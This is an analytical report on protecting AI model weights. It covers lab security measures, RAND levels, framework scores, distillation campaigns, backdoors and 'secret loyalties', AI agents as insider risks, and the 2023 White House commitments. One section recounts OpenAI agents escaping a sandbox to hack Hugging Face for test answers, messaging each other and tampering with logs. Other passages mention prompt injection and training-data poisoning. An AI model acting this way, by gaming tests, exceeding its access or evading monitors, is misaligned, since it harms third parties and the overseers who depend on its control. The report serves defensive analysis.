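Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the security effort that began in April. The company had decided its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses", so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had met them by early summer. OpenAI made a similar move in August.

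Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only by approved routes.

Both measures are sensible but surprisingly late. In October 2024, Anthropic announced plans to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights, and in May 2025 it described outbound limits and temporary permissions as part of ASL-3. Yet in 2026 it still had standing access to reduce and clusters that could send data out by default. The 2025 account may have been accurate, because a control can exist without covering every machine, but a reader could easily have thought the company was better protected than it was.

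### OpenAI, Meta and the hires from intelligence agencies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the risk that a company's most valuable weights may belong to models it hasn't released. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article on the security of companies' internal models, the framework requires extra safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached or is expected to reach "Critical" capability in one of the risk areas OpenAI tracks, whether or not OpenAI ever releases the model.

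The article supports the principle but describes the details as vague or missing. It also points out that a company may never test some internal models, such as versions made for a small research project, against the threshold. Others may be more dangerous than any model on sale without being clearly "Critical". A thief might want either kind, but the rule would not require stronger protection for them.

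On November 24, 2026, the Financial Times reported that, to counter spying, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, has been OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission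 to visit.

In the documents it filed before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its staff.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, which few AI researchers do. They should be especially useful against planted recruits and coerced employees, the attackers whom Anthropic's standard excludes. But hiring them is only a first step, and there is little public evidence of how well it has worked. Prosecutors say that the recorder at OpenAI was planted more than a year after Mahairas arrived, and that staff found it within about two days. This could reasonably be seen as a failure to prevent the act or a success in detecting it.

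Thiergart said in 2025 that most people regarded Google as one of the leaders in security, though she also cited the theft for which Ding was later convicted. Reputation is poor evidence, and none of this is enough to rank Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI against the others. A company that publishes its weaknesses will also look worse than one that does not, even if its own protection is better.

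### Estimates on RAND's scale

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that perhaps a few of the most advanced had started on parts of SL4, while some companies seemed to be much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she works with people from across the industry and may well have known things she couldn't repeat, so her estimate is worth taking seriously, although nobody else can check it.

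She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected this to become less common. RAND rules out the practice from SL2 upwards.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at about SL3 a year later. It compares some of their published controls with RAND's requirements, mainly those of Anthropic, since OpenAI has published less detail. Extending the comparison to a few more of Anthropic's measures gives a mixed result:

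| Measure | What Anthropic has disclosed | Where it appears in RAND's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 5.2% of employees in May 2025, including related roles | SL3 asks for 5%, or two dozen people if that is more |
| Only approved software on staff devices | In use | SL4 |
| Outbound data limits | In use, enforced by network controls | SL4 requires hardware to enforce them |
| Confidential computing | Full adoption was a possible research topic in February 2026 | SL4, where available |
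| Isolated network | Prototypes by October 2026 | SL5 |

An estimate of SL3 with some elements of SL4 fits this table. But the table covers only five measures, and one missing measure is enough for a thief. Anthropic, for example, hasn't disclosed how many copies of its weights exist or how many people can access them. RAND's lists of measures are only its best guess at what would stop each class of attacker. A company could have everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group if an administrator set up one of the controls badly.

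The article also cites Anthropic's recent mistakes as signs of weak basic security. Besides the unauthorised use of Mythos, the company accidentally revealed information about that model in March 2026 through a badly configured publishing system, and later exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These incidents show carelessness, but they are weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which Anthropic guards more strictly than its website or product code.

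### Scores for the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks published by twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so practices that no company has adopted only partly explain the low scores.

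The method checks whether a company's framework sets thresholds in pairs. The first describes a danger, such as a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The second describes the protection then required, such as enough security to stop a criminal group with $1 million from stealing the weights. The company should also explain why that protection would keep the risk within a limit it has stated in advance. A framework that promises only "appropriate security" doesn't specify a level of protection, so there is no way to tell whether the company has reached it.

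Security against theft counts toward the evaluation's risk treatment score, along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score was 21%, and combining the companies' best practices would have earned 54%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, and often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard to say how much security would be enough.

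The evaluation measures what companies have written down, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it has 34% of the security it needs. A company could have excellent security and score badly because its policy is vague, or score well with a precise policy that it ignores. The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. Still, they show that the frameworks give outsiders little to hold the companies to.

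Internal checks were rare too. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Companies have a good reason to keep some security details secret. If a company announced that its alarm goes off when a machine sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would know to stay below that limit. A list of systems still waiting for an upgrade would be even more useful to an attacker. Anthropic gives the risk of helping attackers as one reason for removing details from its public roadmap.

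Anthropic has also removed more from its risk reports over time. In February 2026, its list of ten controls had one marked deletion, in the entry on two-person approval. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it had deleted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. A customer or regulator who reads the public version knows that most of the controls have some limitation, but not whether it is trivial or serious.

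Keeping security weaknesses secret protects a company least against states, the attackers who matter most. A state that has recruited an employee or spent months inside the company's network may already know about weaknesses the public doesn't. Secrecy also makes it easier to put off expensive repairs, since outsiders can't complain about a problem they haven't heard of. But most attackers are not states, and there is no reason to help criminal groups find these weaknesses.

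A reasonable compromise is to publish the results of security tests and keep the methods private. Reporting that outside testers tried and failed to copy the weights would tell the public a lot without giving a thief much help. The companies already have certificates for general standards such as ISO 27001, which require audits, but these mostly confirm that a company manages its security in an orderly way, not that a skilled insider would fail to steal a model.

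### What auditors could check in confidence

An auditor with access to a company's systems could answer some fairly simple questions without publishing anything useful to a thief:

| Question | Confidential check | Result to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know where all its copies are? | Search its storage for files that match the weights | Whether the search found any unlisted copies |
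| Who can reach the weights? | Compare the actual permissions with the approved list | The number of people and programs with access |
| Would the outbound limit stop a theft? | Try to send out a dummy file as large as the model | Whether the system blocked it in time |
| Do colleagues examine requests for access? | Have testers submit requests with poor reasons | The share of requests that staff refused |
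| How many exceptions are there? | Read the internal list of exceptions | Their number, and the age of the oldest |

Anthropic's policy already provides for something similar on paper. Outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a risk report with only legally required deletions. They then publish their opinion of it, including whether the deletions from the public version were reasonable. But the policy requires this review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the reviewers, can request one at other times. A separate yearly review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

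Even a full review of this kind would mean reading the company's account of its security. Testing the security itself is more informative, though a few tests can't prove very much. Suppose that ten independent attempts to steal the weights all fail. If the true chance of success were 26% per attempt, the chance of seeing ten failures would still be:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 5%

Ten failures are therefore good evidence that that kind of attack usually fails, but they don't rule out a one-in-five chance of success. They are also weak evidence about attackers who are better than the testers.

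Auditors would create a new risk, because their notes would describe every weakness they found, and an audit firm might be easier for a spy to break into than an AI company. They could reduce this risk by working in the AI company's offices, using its machines, and taking away only the results they intend to publish.

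## What does guarding the weights leave exposed?

A company could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose much of what makes them valuable. Competitors can train on the model's answers, and employees can take the methods used to build it to another company. An intruder can alter the model without stealing it. The company's own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can misuse the access they need for their work.

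### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, discards the answers that look wrong, and trains the student on the rest until it gives similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The student learns what the answers demonstrate, such as which steps solve a programming problem and in what order. But it doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover. A weak student may copy the style of an expert answer without being able to produce a correct one. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either, because someone collecting programming solutions has no reason to collect refusals.

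Answers are cheap compared with the cost of developing a model. Suppose a company buys 10 billion tokens of answers at an illustrative price of $15 per million:

10,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $150,000

At about four bytes a token, those answers fill only 40 gigabytes. A company selling access to a popular chatbot can send its users terabytes of text a day, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop distillation.

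In April 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" matters because a model trained on another model's answers to common kinds of test question may do well on those tests and much worse on unfamiliar work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven scores would fit this pattern, though models can be uneven for other reasons.

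### The September 2026 warning

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the companies took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

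| Company | When, according to the agencies | Models it improved | Main teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 or earlier | R1 and V3 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 or earlier | Kimi K2 and K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen family | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | Claude and GPT-5 |
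| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Its own models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object that the companies used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around the American developers' terms of use and regional restrictions.

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry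 has a point about the technique, but its response doesn't address the complaint about how the companies got access.

The advisory also has weaknesses. It says DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They also can't have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. They also accuse Moonshot of training on outputs from gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These details don't refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made against some of the same companies, but they are a reason not to rely on every entry in the advisory's lists.

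The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, but this is hard to judge from the figures. Ten billion tokens is only about 0.14% of the seven trillion that Alibaba used to train its small Qwen2-1.5B model. However, a company would use distilled answers mainly in post-training, where a small amount of very good data can make a large difference.

### Why distillation is hard to stop

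The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as their subscription allows. A careful distiller can spread the work across many accounts. If 5,000 accounts collected 10 billion tokens over 100 days, each would receive 20,000 tokens a day, an unremarkable amount for a programmer. The agencies therefore also want AI developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since each may notice only a small part of a campaign.

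Their third suggestion is to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers so the data is less useful for training. This could work, but if the software wrongly flagged an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. Chan reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that China "can never get ahead" by distilling American models. This is broadly true of a company that only imitates, but a company could also use distillation to catch up cheaply and spend the savings on its own research.

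Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces are particularly useful to a distiller because they show how the teacher reached its answer, so developers often hide them from users. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces between models. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper, but the finding does not show that a Chinese company exploited it.

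### Methods that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models, such as a better way to choose training data or a change to the architecture. They also include the knowledge that an obvious idea doesn't work, which can save a competitor months.

A clear description of such a method might take ten kilobytes, one hundred-millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. A researcher could explain it to a friend in five minutes or remember it in a new job. No limit on outgoing data will stop that, and no alarm will go off. A company can let its staff use a model without letting them copy the weights, but researchers can't easily improve a method they aren't allowed to understand.

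Earlier incidents at OpenAI show that such secrets can be in many places. The hacker who got into its messaging systems in 2023 took technical details from a staff forum. Prosecutors say that unpublished research was discussed in the room with the hidden recorder. Former employees complained about how much they could see in the shared code repository.

Whether a method is worth more than the weights depends on what the thief can do with it. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to train models would save $300 million a year with a method that gives the same results with 30% less computing, for as long as the advantage lasts. The weights would give it one model, with an average lead of about three months over the best free one. Chinese developers have even more reason to want methods that save computing, because they can't freely buy the most advanced chips. A terrorist group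 that can't train a large model would have no use for the method, so the weights would be far more valuable to it.

Methods also lose value, because other researchers may discover them independently or someone may publish them. A thief may need months to make a method work with different code and data, whereas a copy of the weights gives the same answers as the original from the first day.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the protection of algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped. One measure they discuss is compartmentalisation, which means dividing staff into groups that each know only part of the work. They warn that it reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. The cost is easy to underestimate. Among 200 researchers who can all talk freely, there are 19,900 possible pairs. If a company divides them into ten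 closed groups of 20, only 1,900 pairs remain:

10 × (20 × 19 ÷ 2) = 1,900

Each researcher now knows, and can leak, only about a tenth of the secrets, but more than 90% of the conversations that might have produced a new idea can no longer happen. This restriction may be worthwhile for a few exceptional methods, but applying it to everything could slow a company down more than the occasional leak would.

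Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned with the secrecy of the methods developers use to filter harmful material out of training data. An attacker who knows how a filter works can design material to get past it, so stealing the method can be the first step towards altering a model.

### Changing a model instead of copying it

Someone who can access a model's weights or training data may gain more by changing the model than by stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might favour one government's views in all its answers. Or it might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a programming model could write secure code for most customers but insert flaws into the code it writes for one government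 department.

The most serious possibility they describe is a "secret loyalty". A model with one would pursue the attacker's interests in many situations, without needing a trigger, and hide that it was doing so. They don't think models are capable enough for this yet, but expect they may be soon.

Outsiders can try to corrupt a model by publishing harmful material where developers collect training data, though they can't be sure a developer will use it. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then use the text to get around the model's safeguards. An insider has better options, such as tampering with post-training data, which is usually private and much smaller, and which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less strictly. An insider or intruder could also replace the finished weights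 with an altered version.

They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and ordinary criminals unlikely, since criminals can make more money by stealing weights or demanding ransoms. They also worry about senior executives, who may be able to override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. The usual advice to have a more senior person approve sensitive changes doesn't protect against these executives.

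Defences against theft may not detect any of this, because no large file leaves the building and the original model may still answer normal questions well. Engineers also cannot read the weights as they would read a program, because no single number corresponds to a rule such as "insert a flaw here".

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor too. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 10 million requests. A test of 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would set off the backdoor about 100 times in that day.

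The defences that Banerjee and Aarne describe detect different kinds of tampering:

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | A finished model that someone has replaced, or changes without the required approval | Tampering during training, or by people with the authority to approve it |
| Data auditing | Crude or familiar harmful material, and data of unknown origin | Well-disguised material in a very large collection |
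| Testing a model's answers | Lost abilities and consistent political bias | A backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know |
| Examining the weights | Some backdoors that tests of the answers miss | Backdoors designed to avoid detection |

The most dependable of these checks detects a replaced model. Software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the approved weights. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash, so the company can regularly compare the hash of the model answering customers with that of the approved one. A match shows only that nobody has changed the model since the company approved it, so this check can't detect earlier tampering.

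The weights change constantly during training, so there is no approved version to compare them with. Saving the weights at every step would let investigators look for the moment when something went wrong. But for a one-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, that would take 100,000 terabytes of storage, not counting the training data and other records investigators would need.

A filter that catches 99.9% of the harmful material in training data may not be accurate enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which Anthropic researchers created a backdoor with 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, in models with up to 13 billion weights. If the same amount were enough for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker would need to supply about 287 million tokens to get that much past the filter, which is only 0.0003% of the training data. Nobody has shown that the result holds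 for models of that size.

Auditors can learn more by examining the weights, but to protect the weights from theft, they would have to work inside the secure environment with approved tools. That would be slower than working from their own copy, but probably worth it for a model that governments or banks depend on.

### AI models as insiders

Companies also give their own models access that an intruder would want. Delaney and colleagues point out that models used inside a company may work with its code, training systems, security controls and even weights. They warn that such a model could try to copy its own weights or interfere with the training of its successor.

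*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) argues that organisations doing high-stakes work should treat AI models as possible insider threats. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It is mainly about the US government, which now runs models on classified networks and has a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users.

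Official definitions of insider risk require authorised access and an action that causes harm, but not bad intentions. AI models already have authorised access, and in experiments they have sabotaged work, lied to the people overseeing them and tried to copy their own weights. Yet most official programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models.

Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring failed. They also want rules about which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial experiment won't necessarily do so in normal use.

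### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face came a month after the memo. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

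An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part. Together they took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances the company had to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
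| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

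OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. Staff had found evidence that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood how important this was.

The agents also got further into OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure on July 19, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test the same day, a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

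OpenAI does not list weights among what the agents took. The agents were looking for test answers, and controlling part of a cloud system doesn't necessarily give access to the weights. But eight days passed between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. A thief with a fast connection could copy a model in far less time.

The attack could also have compromised the integrity of models that developers all over the world download from Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

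### How much is an AI agent like a human insider?

OpenAI's agents started with limited access to its systems and expanded that access from the inside, as a dishonest employee might. Many defences against insiders also apply to agents, such as giving each agent only the access its task requires, keeping logs where it can't edit them, and investigating the first odd event instead of waiting for more.

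The agents behaved more like an employee who cheats to meet a target than like a spy. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Impossible targets encourage people to cheat, and they seem to have the same effect on models trained to keep trying.

The comparison with human insiders is weaker on the number of participants. Human insiders usually act alone, because every attempt to recruit a colleague risks exposure. In this case about 1,200 agents cooperated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, though OpenAI says this did not affect the records its monitors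 read.

The rule that two people must approve a risky action also works less well for agents. Two copies of one model have the same weights and may fail in the same way, so a second copy's approval adds little protection. The second approval should come from a person or a very different model.

Models also have no career to lose and no fear of prison. A background check would be pointless, but a company can do better by testing a model thousands of times before giving it access. It can also read the model's reasoning and record everything the model does without the privacy objections that come with monitoring employees. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

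Even good test results leave some risk when a company runs many agents. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when it used the instructions and software that its customers get. Suppose one run in five would otherwise have tried this. A hundredfold reduction brings the rate down to one in 500, but the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs is still:

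1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

One attempt may be enough if the agent can tell the others what it has found.

An outsider can also make a model act against the company using it, without bribes or threats, by hiding instructions in material the model reads. This method is called prompt injection. The US agencies say MiniMax used it to try to convince Anthropic's programming tool that it was a MiniMax product, a deception that would be unlikely to work on a human employee.

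Finally, a company can switch off a model, but it can't make a former employee forget its secrets. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights, but six days later it found another version still running.

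## Did the 2023 White House commitments cover these threats?

On July 21, 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights from hackers and insiders. This was the third of their eight commitments and the only one about the security of weights. The others covered subjects from safety testing to labels for AI-generated images.

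### Who signed, and what the promises were worth

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought they included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model. He and his colleagues went through the announcement line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

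Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The list does not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

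The promises have no legal force, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) pointed out. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, without specifying whose regulations would count. President Biden followed the promises with an executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Trump rescinded on his first day in office in January 2025. That did not undo the companies' own commitments, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

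Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the commitments would help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Safety tests and public reports would give the FTC evidence to compare with a company's claims.

This argument is much weaker for weights. The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, but not on how they protect the weights. A company could therefore have poor security without telling the FTC or anyone else, and still keep its promise to report. It would still have trouble denying that it had promised security, especially if it had published the commitments on its own website, as OpenAI did in *Moving AI governance forward*.

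### What the third commitment asks for

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the text of the July 2023 commitments. The third is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", which the document explains in three further sentences.

Companies first promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", so the protection of weights depends on how well a company already protects its best secrets. That standard might be high at a company with decades of experience guarding chip designs. But Google's protections had already failed without its knowledge when it signed, three months after Linwei Ding's last known uploads of its confidential documents and five months before it discovered them. A young company might have even less security in place, and Bill Drexel of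 CNAS warned that newer laboratories might not fully recognise how hard China would try to steal their models.

Next, companies must limit access to "those whose job function requires it". This need-to-know rule is one of the most useful defences against insiders. However, each company decides whose job requires access, and the rule doesn't cap the number of people. A company could let 1,000 engineers read the full weights and argue that every one of them needed to. The commitment also doesn't distinguish between using a model and being able to copy its files, which RAND later made one of its most important distinctions. Government officials have since considered firmer limits. A 2026 federal framework for reviewing new models would apparently restrict how a company's own employees use a model during the review, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller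 AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

The companies also promised a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This is unusually concrete for a voluntary pledge, but detection is only part of an insider threat programme. The "safeguards" in the heading could include vetting, two-person approval and checks on departing staff, but the companies didn't specifically promise any of them.

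Finally, companies must keep unreleased weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to prevent unauthorized release. This applies both in storage and in use, so encrypting the stored files would not be enough. "Appropriately" is vague, so one company might prepare for criminals and another for a major power's intelligence service, and both could say they had kept the promise. On RAND's scale, the first might need SL3 and the second SL5.

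The commitments also leave a gap when one company hosts another's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed, and all host Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's weights are core intellectual property for Anthropic's business, not Amazon's, so Amazon's promise, read literally, would not cover them. Contracts between the companies may fill this gap. The commitments don't mention cloud customers, contractors or outside testers, although outsiders with legitimate access played a part in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks and in the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos.

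Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to make the same promises. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights means little for them. They recommend separate commitments for different parts of the supply chain. A commitment for cloud providers, for instance, could have required them to protect their customers' weights as strictly as their own.

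### Which models the promise covers

The third commitment covers only the unreleased weights of models "in scope". In July 2023, this meant models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier. For language models, the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier.

This definition would have made little sense for most of the companies that joined in September. IBM or Salesforce could have trained its best model yet and still had no duty to guard it, because the model was weaker than GPT-4. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore applies to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. The wording of the third commitment stayed the same.

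The change matters more than it first appears. Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power, and the best model anyone has released scores 100. The two definitions would then treat some unreleased models differently:

| Unreleased model | July 2023 definition | September 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 120; the company's previous best scored 100 | Covered | Covered |
| Scores 70; the company's previous best scored 60 | Not covered | Covered |
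| Scores 120; the company has since trained one that scores 150 | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Scores 90 but is exceptionally good at hacking; the company's best scores 100 | Not covered | Not covered |

The third row results from an oddity in the September wording. In July, the White House compared new models with released ones, but in September it compared them with the best model the company had "produced", released or not. A company that trained two secret models might therefore not have to give the weaker one special protection, even if it was better than any released model. This was probably unintentional, but companies do keep such models for research, and thieves would want them.

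The last row follows from the word "overall", which appears in both versions. Fist said in July that the commitments seemed to leave out specialised systems. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get promises from everyone who could build one, because they far outnumber frontier developers.

It is also unclear whether the "current" frontier moves. If it is fixed at July 2023, the commitments would cover nearly every leading model released since then. If it moves, they stop covering a model as soon as a competitor releases a better one, even though theft of the model's weights could do just as much harm as before.

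Closed models that are already on sale raise a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 as a product but never published its weights, so the weights are still unreleased in the ordinary sense of the word. This suggests that the promise still covers a closed model after launch. But if the frontier moves with each release, a new model becomes the frontier on the day it goes on sale and is no longer ahead of it. The promise could then lapse just as the company copies the weights to many more servers, leaving it free to relax its security, although a sensible company wouldn't.

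The White House did not explain whether the September definition also replaced the July one for the first seven companies. The difference is small for a company at the frontier until it has several unreleased models, but it could determine whether the promise covers the next model from a company that has fallen behind.

### Who made the proprietary-information criticism?

It is surprisingly hard to find anyone who made the exact criticism that the commitments protected companies' proprietary information but neglected cybersecurity and insider threats.

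Heikkila (2024) assessed the commitments' first year for MIT Technology Review in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, interviewing the companies, examining developments point by point and arguing for regulating AI. But someone can support regulation without thinking that the companies' promises ignored insiders, and most other published criticism concerns different faults.

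Two reactions to the commitments were close to the opposite of the criticism. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the third commitment mentions insider threats by name. They also connected it to warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, that countries such as China might steal leading companies' models. Their main complaints were about other omissions, including how companies would decide whether to publish a model's weights. Drexel called it "essential" to highlight the need for safeguards against hackers and insiders.

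The founder of an AI security company was harsher in Help Net Security's *Why the “voluntary AI commitments” extracted by the White House*. He compared the commitments to a promise by arms manufacturers to keep advanced missiles away from terrorists, which nobody could oppose and commits them to very little. He considered the lack of continuous monitoring of AI systems and the lack of human oversight to be the fundamental omissions, and did not count insider threats among them. He also slightly misdescribed the third commitment as protecting "sensitive information related to model weights", when the companies had promised to protect the weights themselves. Someone who read only a summary like this could easily conclude that the promise was about proprietary information.

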